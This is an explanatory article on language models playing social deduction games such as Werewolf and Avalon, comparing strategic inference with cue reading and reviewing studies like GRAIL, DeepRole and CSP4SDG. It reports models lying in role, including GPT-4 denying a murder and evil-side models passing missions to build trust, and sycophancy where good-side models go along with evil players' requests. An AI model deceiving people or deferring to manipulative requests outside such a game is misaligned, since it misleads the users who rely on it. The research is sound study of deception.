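# Strategic Inference and Behavioral Cue Reading in Social Deduction Games Played by Language Models

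## What are social deduction games, and which two skills catch a deceiver in them?

In a social deduction game, players hold secret roles. A minority know who their partners are and lie to hide it from the majority, who know only their own roles and have to find the liars by talking and voting. Dimitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, invented the best known of these games, Mafia, in 1986, and many players now call it Werewolf. Since about 2023, researchers have also had language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) play these games to see how well the models lie and whether they notice when another player is lying.

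A player in a social deduction game can catch a liar by working out who stood to gain from a vote or an accusation, or by judging who sounds guilty. Both methods often lead to the same person, and then a correct vote doesn't show which one the voter used. Most experiments on language models have this problem at some point because of the games' rules.

### Werewolf

Andrew Plotkin learned the game in 1997 and replaced its gangsters with werewolves. He sets out the usual rules in *A Mind Game* (2010). The game needs at least seven people, including a moderator. Players get secret cards that assign two of them to be werewolves, one to be the Seer, who is on the village's side, and the rest to be ordinary villagers. The werewolves learn each other's identity on the first night, while the ordinary villagers start out knowing only their own role.

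Play alternates between night and day. At night everyone closes their eyes. The werewolves open theirs and silently agree on a villager to kill. Then the Seer points at one player, and the moderator signals whether that player is a werewolf. In the morning the moderator announces the victim, who turns over their card and may not speak again. The survivors then talk, and may say anything, until a majority votes to kill somebody. That player turns over their card too. The village wins when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win when there are as many werewolves as villagers left.

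The Seer has the best information in the village and good reason to hide it, since the werewolves would almost certainly kill a known Seer the next night. A werewolf can also claim to be the Seer and make up results. As for the ordinary villagers, all they have to go on is what people say, how they vote and who dies. This is more than it sounds, because every card that a dead player turns over lets the survivors reread the earlier votes. Once the village knows that a player was a werewolf, it matters who tried to save her. (Under Davidoff's own rules, players whom the village killed kept their identity secret, which leaves much less to reason from.)

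Experimenters change the rules to suit their question. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) uses ten players and removes the Seer, whose nightly check would give the villagers a reliable signal. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to one mafioso, one detective (the Seer under another name) and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then have a single conversation in which the detective knows the truth, the mafioso lies, and the remaining villager has to choose between them.

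### Avalon and its relatives

Avalon is a version of an older game, The Resistance, and has no nightly killings. A good majority tries to complete missions (also called quests), and an evil minority tries to sabotage them. *From Text to Tactic* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the round that language models play in its test environment. A leader proposes a team of a fixed size. All players vote on the team at the same time, then see how everyone voted. If a strict majority approves, each team member secretly chooses to pass or fail the mission, and the players learn only how many chose each. Usually one fail is enough for the mission to fail. If a majority does not approve the team, the next player becomes leader and proposes again. Evil wins if three of the five missions fail.

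After three successes for the good side, one evil player, the Assassin, gets a last chance to name Merlin, the good player who knows who the evil players are. If the Assassin guesses right, evil wins. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know too much. The evil players also know which side everyone is on. The ordinary good players, the Servants, do not, but they sometimes pretend to have secret knowledge to draw the Assassin's attention.

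Some studies leave out the special roles. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) use four good and two evil players and drop Merlin, because they want to study how players detect deception rather than how they produce it. Small rules also affect what players can infer from votes. In the published rules of The Resistance, evil wins if five teams in a row are rejected, so a good player has every reason to approve the fifth, and a "no" vote is strong evidence that the player is evil. Light and colleagues send the fifth team on its mission without a vote, which removes that evidence.

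Researchers also use Among Us and Secret Hitler. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) adapts Among Us for language models. In that game, crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while impostors kill them one by one, and the survivors meet to compare stories and vote someone out. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority and a hidden fascist minority elect governments that pass policies from a shuffled deck. The fascists win by passing enough fascist policies or by getting the player with the Hitler card elected chancellor late in the game.

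### Two ways to find a werewolf

*Strategic inference* means working out a player's hidden role by considering what each role would gain from the observed votes, claims and moves. *Cue reading* means judging a player's role from surface behavior such as hesitation, aggression, wording, facial expression or tone of voice.

Nine people are playing Werewolf. On the first day the village votes out Ruth, and her card shows that she was a werewolf. Lena had voted against Ruth while the count was still close, and Oskar had tried to swing the vote from Ruth to Lena shortly before it closed. After a second night six players are left, one of them a werewolf, and Mina, an ordinary villager, has to decide whom to accuse. When she questions them, Oskar answers late and trips over his sentences, while Lena is relaxed. Mina accuses Oskar, and she could have reached that decision in either of two ways. She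 could reason that Ruth's partner had a lot to gain from saving her, while a villager had no reason to try unless he wrongly suspected Lena. Or she could notice that Oskar sounds as if he is hiding something.

Now suppose the votes are the same but the two players' manners are swapped. Oskar is calm and fluent, while Lena falters and snaps at Mina for asking. A cue reader now accuses Lena, but someone who reasons from the votes still accuses Oskar. Lena helped to kill Ruth, a werewolf, when her vote counted, which would have hurt her own side if she were Ruth's partner.

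Strategic inference can be wrong here. A werewolf may sacrifice a partner to look innocent, and a thoughtful Mina would allow for that. Her conclusion, like the cue reader's, is probable rather than certain.

### Adding up the evidence

Both kinds of reasoning can be combined in one sum. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The statistician I. J. Good, who used the method in wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, states the rule in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

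Write $D$ for "this player is a deceiver", $H$ for "this player is honest", $m$ for the player's moves and $c$ for the player's manner. Then

$$\log\frac{P(D\mid m,c)}{P(H\mid m,c)}=\log\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}+\log\frac{P(m\mid D)}{P(m\mid H)}+\log\frac{P(c\mid D)}{P(c\mid H)}$$

In words, the log-odds that a player is a deceiver equal the prior log-odds, plus the evidence from moves, plus the evidence from manner.

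Made-up numbers and base-2 logarithms keep the arithmetic for Mina's game easy. One of the five other players is a werewolf, so the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the first term is −2. Suppose a werewolf would try to rescue a partner four times in five, and an honest player would make the same move one time in five. The rescue attempt then adds 2, because it is four times as likely from a werewolf, and voting against Ruth subtracts 2. Suppose also that werewolves sound nervous two thirds of the time and villagers one third, though real cues may be much weaker. Sounding nervous then adds 1 and sounding calm subtracts 1.

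| | Prior | Moves | Manner | Total | Probability of being the werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene, Oskar | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 67% |
| First scene, Lena | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 | 3% |
| Second scene, Oskar | −2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 33% |
| Second scene, Lena | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 | 11% |

In the second scene, Mina should still suspect Oskar more than Lena, though with much less confidence. If she had ignored the votes, she would have reversed that order, putting Lena at 33% and Oskar at 11%. If the votes had been weaker evidence and manner stronger evidence, accusing Lena would have been correct. Reading cues can therefore be rational. It helps whenever the cue is *diagnostic*, meaning that deceivers and honest players show it at different rates. Whether such cues exist, and how strong they are, has to be measured.

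The simple sum assumes that vote and tone are independent within each group, so that among werewolves, or among honest players, knowing how a player voted tells Mina nothing about how that player will sound. That assumption could fail if Oskar stumbles because Mina has just confronted him about his vote, and an innocent Oskar would have stumbled too. The third term should then compare how likely a werewolf and a villager are to sound nervous *given that they cast that vote and are now answering for it*. That ratio may be close to 1, and adding the usual weight for nervousness instead would count the vote twice.

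The sum also treats each player separately, although the number of werewolves is fixed, so evidence that clears Lena makes everyone else a little more suspect. Rahimirad and colleagues account for this in their Avalon program by ruling out every assignment of roles that does not contain exactly two evil players.

If deceivers behave exactly as honest players would, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and nobody learns anything. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that, in a game with no detective, the mafia can copy any strategy the citizens adopt until they hold a majority, so the citizens can do no better than eliminate players at random. Detection therefore depends on deceivers playing imperfectly.

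### Where the likelihoods come from

Strategic inference and cue reading both need likelihoods, meaning the probability of some behavior for each role. In strategic inference, the player derives them from payoffs by working out what a sensible player in each role would probably do to win. In cue reading, the likelihoods come from learned associations, which a person picks up from past games and a language model from training text. For example, if nervous people turned out to be guilty before, this nervous person probably is too.

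The distinction matters when the payoffs change. Under a house rule where a werewolf wins only as the last werewolf alive, Ruth's partner would benefit from letting her die, so an attempt to rescue her would be, if anything, a sign of innocence. Mina could work this out before playing under the new rule. The association between stumbling and guilt comes from games played under the old rule, and may or may not still hold. Mittal's experiment changes the payoffs by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote the Jester out and so wants to look guilty. This is meant to break what Mittal calls cue sufficiency, the condition in which relying on suspicious-looking behavior gives the same choice as reasoning about incentives.

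A program can also learn to associate votes and moves with roles, without reasoning about what players want. The program of Rahimirad and colleagues resembles the formula above. A language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same, and the program shifts its prior by a preset amount accordingly. The language model uses contradictions and slips of secret knowledge as well as behavioral cues, so its part isn't purely cue reading. A neural network estimates each player's role from teams, votes and mission results. It learned how good and evil players tend to act from more than 100,000 recorded games, without being given the payoffs, so under new payoffs it would presumably go wrong in the way a cue reader does. Good use of votes is therefore weaker evidence of strategic inference than it might seem, unless the experimenter has also changed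 the payoffs.

### Claims that anyone can check

Some evidence requires neither skill. If Oskar says he was in the engine room when Mina was there alone, she can catch the lie by remembering where she was, without reasoning about his incentives or judging his tone.

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) builds a role-finding program around this difference. The program sorts game events into four classes. Evidence fixes a player's role, as when a dead player's card is revealed. A phenomenon narrows the possibilities, as when two fail cards show that a mission had at least two evil players on it. Evidence and phenomena are hard constraints, and the program deletes any assignment of roles that violates them. The other two classes only raise the scores of assignments that agree with them. Assertions ("this team is clean") raise scores a lot, and hypotheses (a weak suspicion, a vote) raise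 them a little. In the formula, an assignment that violates a hard constraint has a likelihood of zero, which no amount of nervousness or clever voting can outweigh.

Among Us offers the most material of this kind because every alibi is a statement about a place and a time. Mirakhor's simulator logs where each player was, so an experimenter can check every alibi and accusation. The players can check far fewer because each sees only who else is in the same room. *SocialGrid* (2026), another test environment with crewmates and impostors, makes a similar distinction in its analysis of voting reasons, separating witnessed events such as a kill from surface impressions such as "erratic" movement.

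Refuting a claim proves that it was false, but not that the speaker is a deceiver. Avalon's Servants bluff to protect Merlin, and Xu and colleagues found enough false role claims by good players to label those games separately. Language models also say false things by mistake. In Mirakhor's benchmark, a filter on what the agents say cut hallucinations among honest crewmates from 26.3% to 7.8%. Innocent crewmates played by models commonly give made-up alibis. Checking the facts can expose a falsehood, but working out who would have wanted to tell it often takes strategic inference. An experiment that gives credit for "detecting deception" should assess these two steps separately.

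### Why researchers use these games, and how they score them

Earlier tests of deception in language models mostly looked at whether a model would state a falsehood, or which of two options it would pick when given a goal. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, argue that this leaves out open-ended deception in pursuit of a longer-term goal, which a game produces without a script. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) records an early case from the text game Hoodwinked, in which GPT-4, playing the killer, denied a murder that another player had just reported seeing. The games are also convenient because the experimenter knows every role, so there is no dispute afterwards about who was lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Among Us yields speech, moves and outcomes in one dataset.

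Researchers often say they are testing *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use these to predict their behavior. Mina can get the impression that Oskar sounds shifty without theory of mind, but she needs it to reason about the vote, because she has to consider what Ruth's partner wanted and what that partner knew that the villagers did not.

In *self-play* one model fills every seat, and in *cross-play* different models face each other. The choice affects what a win rate can mean. When one model plays both sides, a win for the village may come from sharp villagers or from clumsy werewolves, and both are the same model. Costa and Vicente get around this by mixing ten models, among them Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 3 Mini, across the three surviving roles of their small game, over 14,000 games. They then fit

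$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d)$$

where $p$ is the mafia's chance of winning, $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. (This $m$ is a skill, not the moves of the earlier formula.) With self-play alone there would be one win rate per model and three unknowns to explain it.

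Even a well-designed tournament records only who won. To track what players believe during a game, an experimenter can use *belief elicitation*, which means asking a player at fixed points how likely each other player is to hold a hidden role. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form, in which the game program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for, once before the discussion and again between messages. Researchers can compare these answers to see which message changed a player's mind, which they can't learn from the final vote alone.

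*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events turn out true. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% chance of being an impostor to each of a hundred players over many games, about seventy of them should be impostors. A player can be well calibrated without any skill at detecting deceivers. If two of the other eight players in a game are werewolves, a villager who always gives each of the eight a 25% chance of being a werewolf is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified either werewolf.

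## How far can votes and outcomes alone identify the deceivers?

Every game of Avalon leaves a public record of who went on each mission, how everyone voted on the team, and how the mission ended, and no player can falsify it. Someone who ignored the discussion could still use logic alone to narrow down who is evil from that record. Any further conclusions would depend on what they think an evil player would do.

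### A worked example

Five players, A to E, play without special roles, and two of them are evil. An outside observer watches A and B go on a mission, which fails. C and D go on the next one, and it fails too. Good players have to pass every mission, so each failed team had at least one evil player. With only two evil players in the game, each team had exactly one, and E must be good. Four evil pairs are still possible (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D). Nothing favors one pair over another, so A, B, C and D each have a 0.5 probability of being evil.

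Rahimirad and colleagues gave this puzzle to language models, adding that each evil player sabotages a mission 70% of the time. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, failed to work out that E is not evil. They had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). Larger models solved the puzzle. The 70% figure doesn't affect the answer, because under each of the four pairs, two evil players have each sabotaged once, so the factor is always 0.7 × 0.7 and cancels out.

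Now A, C and E go on a third mission, and it succeeds. This time the sabotage rate matters, because any evil player on that team must have chosen to pass. We assume that each evil player sabotages with probability $s$, independently of any evil partners on the team.

| Evil pair | Evil players on the team | Chance of success | Probability of the pair if $s$ = 0.7 | Probability of the pair if $s$ = 0.3 |
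|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | both | $(1-s)^2$ | 5% | 17% |
| A and D | A | $1-s$ | 18% | 24% |
| B and C | C | $1-s$ | 18% | 24% |
| B and D | none | 1 | 59% | 35% |

Adding up the pairs that contain A gives A's probability of being evil, which works out as

$$P(A\text{ is evil})=\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If evil players sabotage 70% of the time, A falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and B rises to 0.77. If they sabotage only 30% of the time, A falls to 0.41 and B rises to 0.59. The observer has seen the same missions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often evil players sabotage.

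Neither rate fits this mission well, because evil needs three failures to win and already had two. If A or C had been evil, they could have won immediately by playing a fail card, and they had nothing to gain from waiting. So $s$ should be close to 1 on this mission, and the observer can be nearly sure that B and D are the evil pair. A calculation with a fixed sabotage rate does not capture this because it gives the same answer regardless of mission order.

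The order would also be different in a standard game. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) lists the team sizes in five-player Avalon as two, three, two, three and three, so the team of A, C and E would go second, after one failure instead of two. An evil A who had just been on a failed mission would then have a good reason to pass the next one and look innocent. In that game 0.23 is a reasonable figure for A, and 0.41 might be too.

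Ellawela also measured how often language models are that patient. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played 188 games, most with the model set to think only briefly before each decision. When the model was set to think longer, evil players passed early missions to build trust in 9 of 12 games, compared with 0 of 6 matching games and 27 of 76 other five-player games at the brief setting. The samples are small, but they suggest that $s$ is a choice that varies with the player. An observer who expects saboteurs to act early would therefore clear too many of those who wait.

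The calculation can include votes in the same way. An evil player left off a team knows whether the team is clean, and a good player usually doesn't. Suppose an evil player left off a team votes against it 60% of the time if it is clean and 20% of the time if a partner is on it, while a good player left off a team votes against it 40% of the time. If B and D both vote against sending A, C and E, and $s$ is 0.7, B's probability of being evil rises from 77% to 91%. Again, all of these rates are guesses about how people act on what they know.

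Some players can also infer more than an outside observer. If A is good, A knows that B is evil as soon as their two-person mission fails, and then only has to work out whether C or D is the other evil player. Once both missions have failed, the observer can infer E's role too, so E knows no more than the observer does.

### How often failed missions settle the matter

Most games end with more than one possible evil pair. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 250 five-player games and counted how many evil pairs the failed missions still allowed from one good player's point of view. Only one pair was left in 12 of the games. In the other 238, two to six pairs remained, and a random pick among them would be right 28.9% of the time. Across all 250 games, a random pick among the remaining pairs would be right about 32% of the time, roughly double the one-in-six chance of being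 right by naming two of the other four players at random.

That 32% is a low estimate of how much can be inferred from the record, because it uses only failed missions and ignores successful missions, votes and proposals, all of which can shift the probabilities considerably. Saad and colleagues compare it with written verdicts by a language model that could also read the discussion. The model named the right pair in 221 of the 238 unsettled games, and the researchers conclude that the dialogue supplied most of the evidence.

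The comparison is biased in favor of the dialogue. The verdicts could also draw on votes and successes, and an AI judge chose each verdict from two candidates. About four times in five, both candidates met the judge's criteria, and it used the true roles to pick the more accurate one. The dialogue also contained clues to the roles by design, because a language model wrote it knowing each speaker's role and following an assigned tactic, and many of the tactics were reserved for evil players.

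### DeepRole: playing well without a word

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent can play Avalon well without language, years before chatbots played the game. Its agent, DeepRole, plays the five-player version with Merlin and the Assassin. It proposes teams, votes and plays mission cards, but doesn't send or read messages.

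DeepRole learned by playing against itself, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays through part of the game, works out how much better each player would have done with a different action, and makes the better actions more likely next time. Repeating this many times produces a strategy for every role. The whole game is too big to search (Serrino and colleagues put it at more than $10^{56}$ distinguishable situations), so the program looks only a short way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate each side's chances of winning from there.

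While it plays, DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal the roles. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

$$b(\rho\mid h)\;\propto\; b(\rho)\times \mathbf{1}[\rho\text{ fits }h]\times\prod_i \pi_i(h,\rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is one complete deal of the roles, $h$ is the public history, and $b(\rho)$ is the starting probability, which is the same for all 60 deals. The middle term is 1 if the deal is possible given the history and 0 if it isn't. The last term is the product, over all players $i$, of the probability that someone with $i$'s role and knowledge would have made $i$'s moves.

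The middle term rules out impossible deals, as logic did for player E. It is necessary because DeepRole calculates each player's likelihood separately. In a deal where both members of a failed team are good, each would have passed, so each one's play looks normal, and the product of the likelihoods alone would give this impossible deal some weight. Serrino and colleagues also tested a version without the deduction step and with a plainer neural network, and it was the weakest of the versions they compared.

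DeepRole's likelihoods come from strategies it found by playing to win in every role, without any records of human games. This is about as pure a case of strategic inference as exists. If the payoffs changed, the program could work out new likelihoods by playing itself under the new rules, without examples from other players.

DeepRole then played with people on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon, in 2,189 games that mixed humans and programs. The humans knew which players were programs and could chat as usual. As the fifth player alongside four humans, DeepRole won 60.0% of its games, compared with 48.1% for a human in that seat. The 60.0% comes from only 80 games. In 37 of them DeepRole was on the good side, where it has to find the spies, and it won 51.4% of those, compared with 40.3% for humans on that side. The standard error is about 8 points, so this difference on its own could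 well be luck.

Serrino and colleagues report far more games in which the other four players were all DeepRole. On the good side, a fifth DeepRole won 34.4% of the time and a human won 25.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the human, who can't talk with the programs and may not understand how they play.

Win rates also mix detection with other skills, such as hiding Merlin. DeepRole's probabilities are more direct evidence of detection. In games where it played with four humans, the probability it assigned to the true pair of spies rose quickly when good won three missions. When three missions failed, it often had not identified the spies. Serrino and colleagues also ran DeepRole on records of human-only games, and the probability it assigned to the true pair also rose as the game went on.

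So votes and outcomes can support strong play. That doesn't mean the talk was worthless, even to DeepRole. The humans had been arguing with each other before they voted, and someone who had just heard a feeble excuse might have voted accordingly. DeepRole would see that vote, and some of what the discussion had revealed would reach it that way. A record without words can still contain the effects of words. (DeepRole has since learned to speak, in a sense. *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (2025) describes Avalocution, a bot that turns its internal beliefs into messages for human players. The messages go one way only.)

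### GRAIL: a record keeper with a language model attached

GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language), the Avalon program of Rahimirad and colleagues, plays only on the good side of the six-player game without Merlin. Like DeepRole, it keeps a running probability for each player, but it takes its likelihoods from recorded games and lets a language model adjust them.

GRAIL keeps track of the game with a *factor graph*, a network with two kinds of nodes. One kind stands for unknown or observed facts, which here are each player's role and the team, vote and result of every mission. The other kind stands for the rules or probabilities that connect those facts. GRAIL updates the graph in five steps.

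1. It enters the latest approved team, the vote on that team and the mission's result. It leaves out rejected proposals, although these can be informative too.
2. A small neural network estimates from this record how likely each player is to be evil. Its 100,000 or so training games, most of them from ProAvalon, contained no chat. Far fewer would have done, since its accuracy stopped improving after about 2,500 to 5,000 games.
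3. The language model, which sees GRAIL's existing beliefs as well as the chat, answers "higher", "lower" or "same" for each player. GRAIL turns the answer into a prior of 0.5 plus or minus a preset amount, or exactly 0.5 for "same". The amount is small early in the game and grows later.
4. A rule in the graph enforces the count of exactly two evil players.
5. The program passes numbers back and forth between the nodes until they settle. For each player, the result compares the best-scoring combination in which that player is evil with the best one in which they are good.

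GRAIL then approves a team if it rates every member as more likely good than evil, though it always approves the first team of the game. When it leads, it picks the players it rates most likely to be good. The language model doesn't make these choices but writes messages to defend them.

The only strict rule in this graph is the number of evil players. The network has to learn from examples that a failed team contains an evil player. It should learn that easily, but when a player logically cannot be evil, GRAIL is not guaranteed to put the probability that they are evil at exactly zero, as DeepRole does.

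Rahimirad and colleagues let the language model answer in words rather than numbers, which such models often handle badly. The model's instructions also mention players who reject every team they are not on, so the "language" signal contains some voting evidence.

### What GRAIL's parts contribute

The researchers tested GRAIL with Meta's Llama 3.1 models at 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. At each size, they also tested one version that used only the graph and another that used only the language model's judgments. The full system won more games than either version at every size. The graph-only version still won 75% of its games with the smallest model, which only wrote messages in that version. The language-only version did much worse with smaller models.

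Rahimirad and colleagues counted each "higher" judgment as an accusation and scored the accusations with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed culprits. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.47, the 70-billion model 0.60 and the 405-billion model 0.73. The researchers then varied how far a judgment could move the prior. With the smallest model, raising the shift from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76. With the largest, accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. So in games between language models, using the chat lowered accuracy when a weak model read it and changed overall accuracy very little when a strong one did. The chat did help GRAIL reach confident, accurate beliefs sooner, by the third mission rather than the fourth or fifth.

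Rahimirad and colleagues also compared GRAIL with agents that left all the reasoning to a language model. Four copies of one agent played the good side against two copies of another, for 20 games per pairing. In these games, GRAIL and ReCon both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. ReCon is a prompting method in which the model forms a view of each player and then reconsiders it from the others' perspectives. The other two agents ran on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

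| Good team | Wins against random players | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1 won 57, which is practically a tie. GRAIL needs much less computation, since it generates about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per game against about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. So a large reasoning model from early 2025 could already do what the graph does. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 could not, and GRAIL with the 8-billion-parameter Llama won more often than the reasoning agent with the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek.

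Some of GRAIL's success probably comes from having teammates who think alike, since one good player doesn't help much in Avalon if the rest of the team keeps voting the wrong way. Against o4-mini, a team of one GRAIL player and three ReCon players won 25% of its games, no better than a team of four ReCon players. Teams with two GRAIL players won 65%, and teams with three won 90%.

When Rahimirad and colleagues gave the plain agent (the one without a graph) Llama models instead of reasoning models, the 405-billion-parameter version won less often than the 70-billion one, contrary to the usual pattern that bigger models do better. Judging by the chat logs, this seems to have happened because good players did what evil players asked. An evil player would write something like "I should be in the party", and the model would go along with it, which the paper calls sycophancy. In GRAIL, such a request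 can still mislead the language model, but it can only shift a prior by a limited amount and doesn't change the record of failed missions.

### GRAIL against people

The human study had 44 participants, all college students. In each game, two humans played evil and one human played good alongside three AI teammates. Every participant played twice, once with GRAIL agents on the good side and once with o4-mini agents, and the order varied between sessions. The researchers didn't tell participants that they were playing with AI. To hide it, they ran two groups at the same time so that six people were in the room, split up the agents' messages and added typing delays. Some participants still noticed that not all the players were human.

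The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. The p-value was 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A Bayesian analysis of the same games gave a 96.7% probability that GRAIL was better. Both results reflect the same moderate evidence that GRAIL is probably better, but 15 games per condition are too few to show how large its advantage is.

Votes on proposed teams provide more data than final results. Rahimirad and colleagues treated a vote against a team as a prediction that it contained an evil player. By this measure, GRAIL judged teams better than the human good players (p = 0.007) and o4-mini (p = 0.010). This is the study's best evidence about detection, but human votes are a noisier sign of what the voter thinks. GRAIL always votes according to its beliefs, while a person might approve a dubious team to avoid a fifth rejection or to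 keep the game moving.

Participants also rated the good players from 1 to 5. They rated GRAIL well above o4-mini for its contribution and the helpfulness of its comments. GRAIL also scored higher than the human good players on helpfulness (p = 0.035), but its lead on contribution was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). Only participants on the evil side rated the human good players, because each game had just one human playing good.

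GRAIL's beliefs were less certain against people than against models, although they still distinguished good players from evil ones by the end. The language signal also changed its beliefs more against people. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that humans deceive better than the models they tested, and that words and behavior matter more in games with humans. This seems plausible, but it rests on comparing GRAIL's beliefs with and without the signal. No graph-only version played against people, so nobody knows how many of the ten wins depended on the chat.

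Several features of the design limit what the 67% can mean:

- The opponents were novices who had just learned the rules, and experienced liars might do better.
- The game had no Merlin, so good players never had to hide what they knew, and nobody on the good side had a reason to bluff.
- The comparison agent, o4-mini, was the weakest of the reasoning agents in the earlier games. The researchers had wanted DeepSeek-R1, but its service was too slow and unreliable for live play.
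- One session ran with two humans and four agents because a participant didn't turn up.
- No game pitted a fully human good team against the human evil players.

The study therefore can't show that a team of GRAILs beats a team of people at finding liars. DeepRole's 2019 games did include a human baseline. Other experiments, discussed later, compare models with human players more directly.

### CSP4SDG: turning talk into constraints

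The role-finding program of Xu and colleagues, CSP4SDG, gives logic a bigger part. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorts the log into hard and soft constraints. A solver then applies the hard ones and scores each deal of the roles $a$ that survives:

$$S(a)=\Big(\prod_{\substack{\text{assertions}\\ \text{true in }a}} w_A\Big)\times\Big(1+\sum_{\substack{\text{hypotheses}\\ \text{true in }a}} w_H\Big)$$

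The weight of an assertion, $w_A$, is much larger than 1, and the weights of hypotheses are below 1. In one setting, a leader's choice of team has a weight of 0.5, a "no" vote 0.2 and a "yes" vote 0.1. In another, the program sets the weights itself, giving more weight to hypotheses that would reduce its uncertainty more. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

In the five-player example, the hard constraints clear E and leave the same four possible evil pairs. The success of the team of A, C and E changes nothing, because an evil player is allowed to pass. A's probability of being evil therefore stays at 0.5, whereas assuming a sabotage rate of 70% would have lowered it to 0.23. The proposal of that team does count as evidence that all three are good, so the pair of B and D scores 1.5 while the other pairs score 1, and A's probability drops to 0.44.

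That number would be the same whether E or D proposed the team, even though E is certainly good and D is a suspect who may want to look helpful. The scoring rule doesn't depend on who is speaking or what they stand to gain, so an evil player's false claim "I am Percival" gets the same large bonus as a true one. Xu and colleagues prove that their soft treatment of assertions comes close to strict logic when every assertion is true, which isn't safe to assume in Avalon. CSP4SDG is good at keeping a story consistent, but it does very little strategic inference.

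It still did better than the language models that Xu and colleagues tested. Their hardest dataset has 21 six-player games between humans, with full chat. The task was to identify each player's exact role, not just whether the player was good or evil. The table shows the average probability each method gave to the correct role, from different players' points of view. Percival is a good player who sees both Merlin and an evil player posing as Merlin, without knowing which is which. The language model is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

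| Seat | Random guessing | Language model alone | Language model shown the solver's answer | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Loyal Servant | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Percival | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Merlin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Assassin | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Seeing the solver's answer helped the model a lot in roles with secret knowledge, only a little as an outside observer, and not at all as the Loyal Servant, an ordinary good player who most needs the help. In every role, the model would have done better by copying the solver's answer than by combining it with its own reading of the chat.

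Scores below random guessing are a reason to suspect the test as well as the model. In a second dataset, of Mafia games, mafia players know everyone's role and have nothing left to infer. In that position, the solver scored 1.00, as it should, and the language model scored between 0.59 and 0.67. The model failed either to keep track of the roles it knew or to report them properly, and the same failure may have lowered the Avalon scores.

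The chat may have contributed to the language model's low score. Xu and colleagues also used a large archive of Avalon games that recorded only missions, votes and roles, with no chat. As an outside observer of six-player games in this archive, the language model scored 0.28, twice its score in the games with chat. The solver scored 0.29 using hard constraints alone and 0.33 with softer evidence added. The comparison is rough because the games are different, but it fits the researchers' view that unfiltered discussion can overwhelm a model. The solver's modest scores also show that the public record reveals little about exact roles. A failed mission points to an evil player, but not to which evil role that player holds.

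Xu and colleagues tested four more models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as observers, and all of them scored 0.15 or 0.16. They conclude that the problem is conceptual and that models will likely still need a solver as they improve. Results from five models from 2024 and early 2025, none of them built to reason at length, can't support that forecast. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had already matched GRAIL without a graph, though in a simpler game.

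Newer models have improved further. Saad and colleagues gave four of them 25 of the games they had generated, including the discussion, and asked for the exact evil pair. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Someone who used only the failed missions and guessed the rest would expect to get about 8, if these 25 games are like the other 225. The models clearly also used information from the votes, the successful missions or the discussion, but their scores can't show which, because the discussion had clues written into it.

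## Do deceivers' words give them away?

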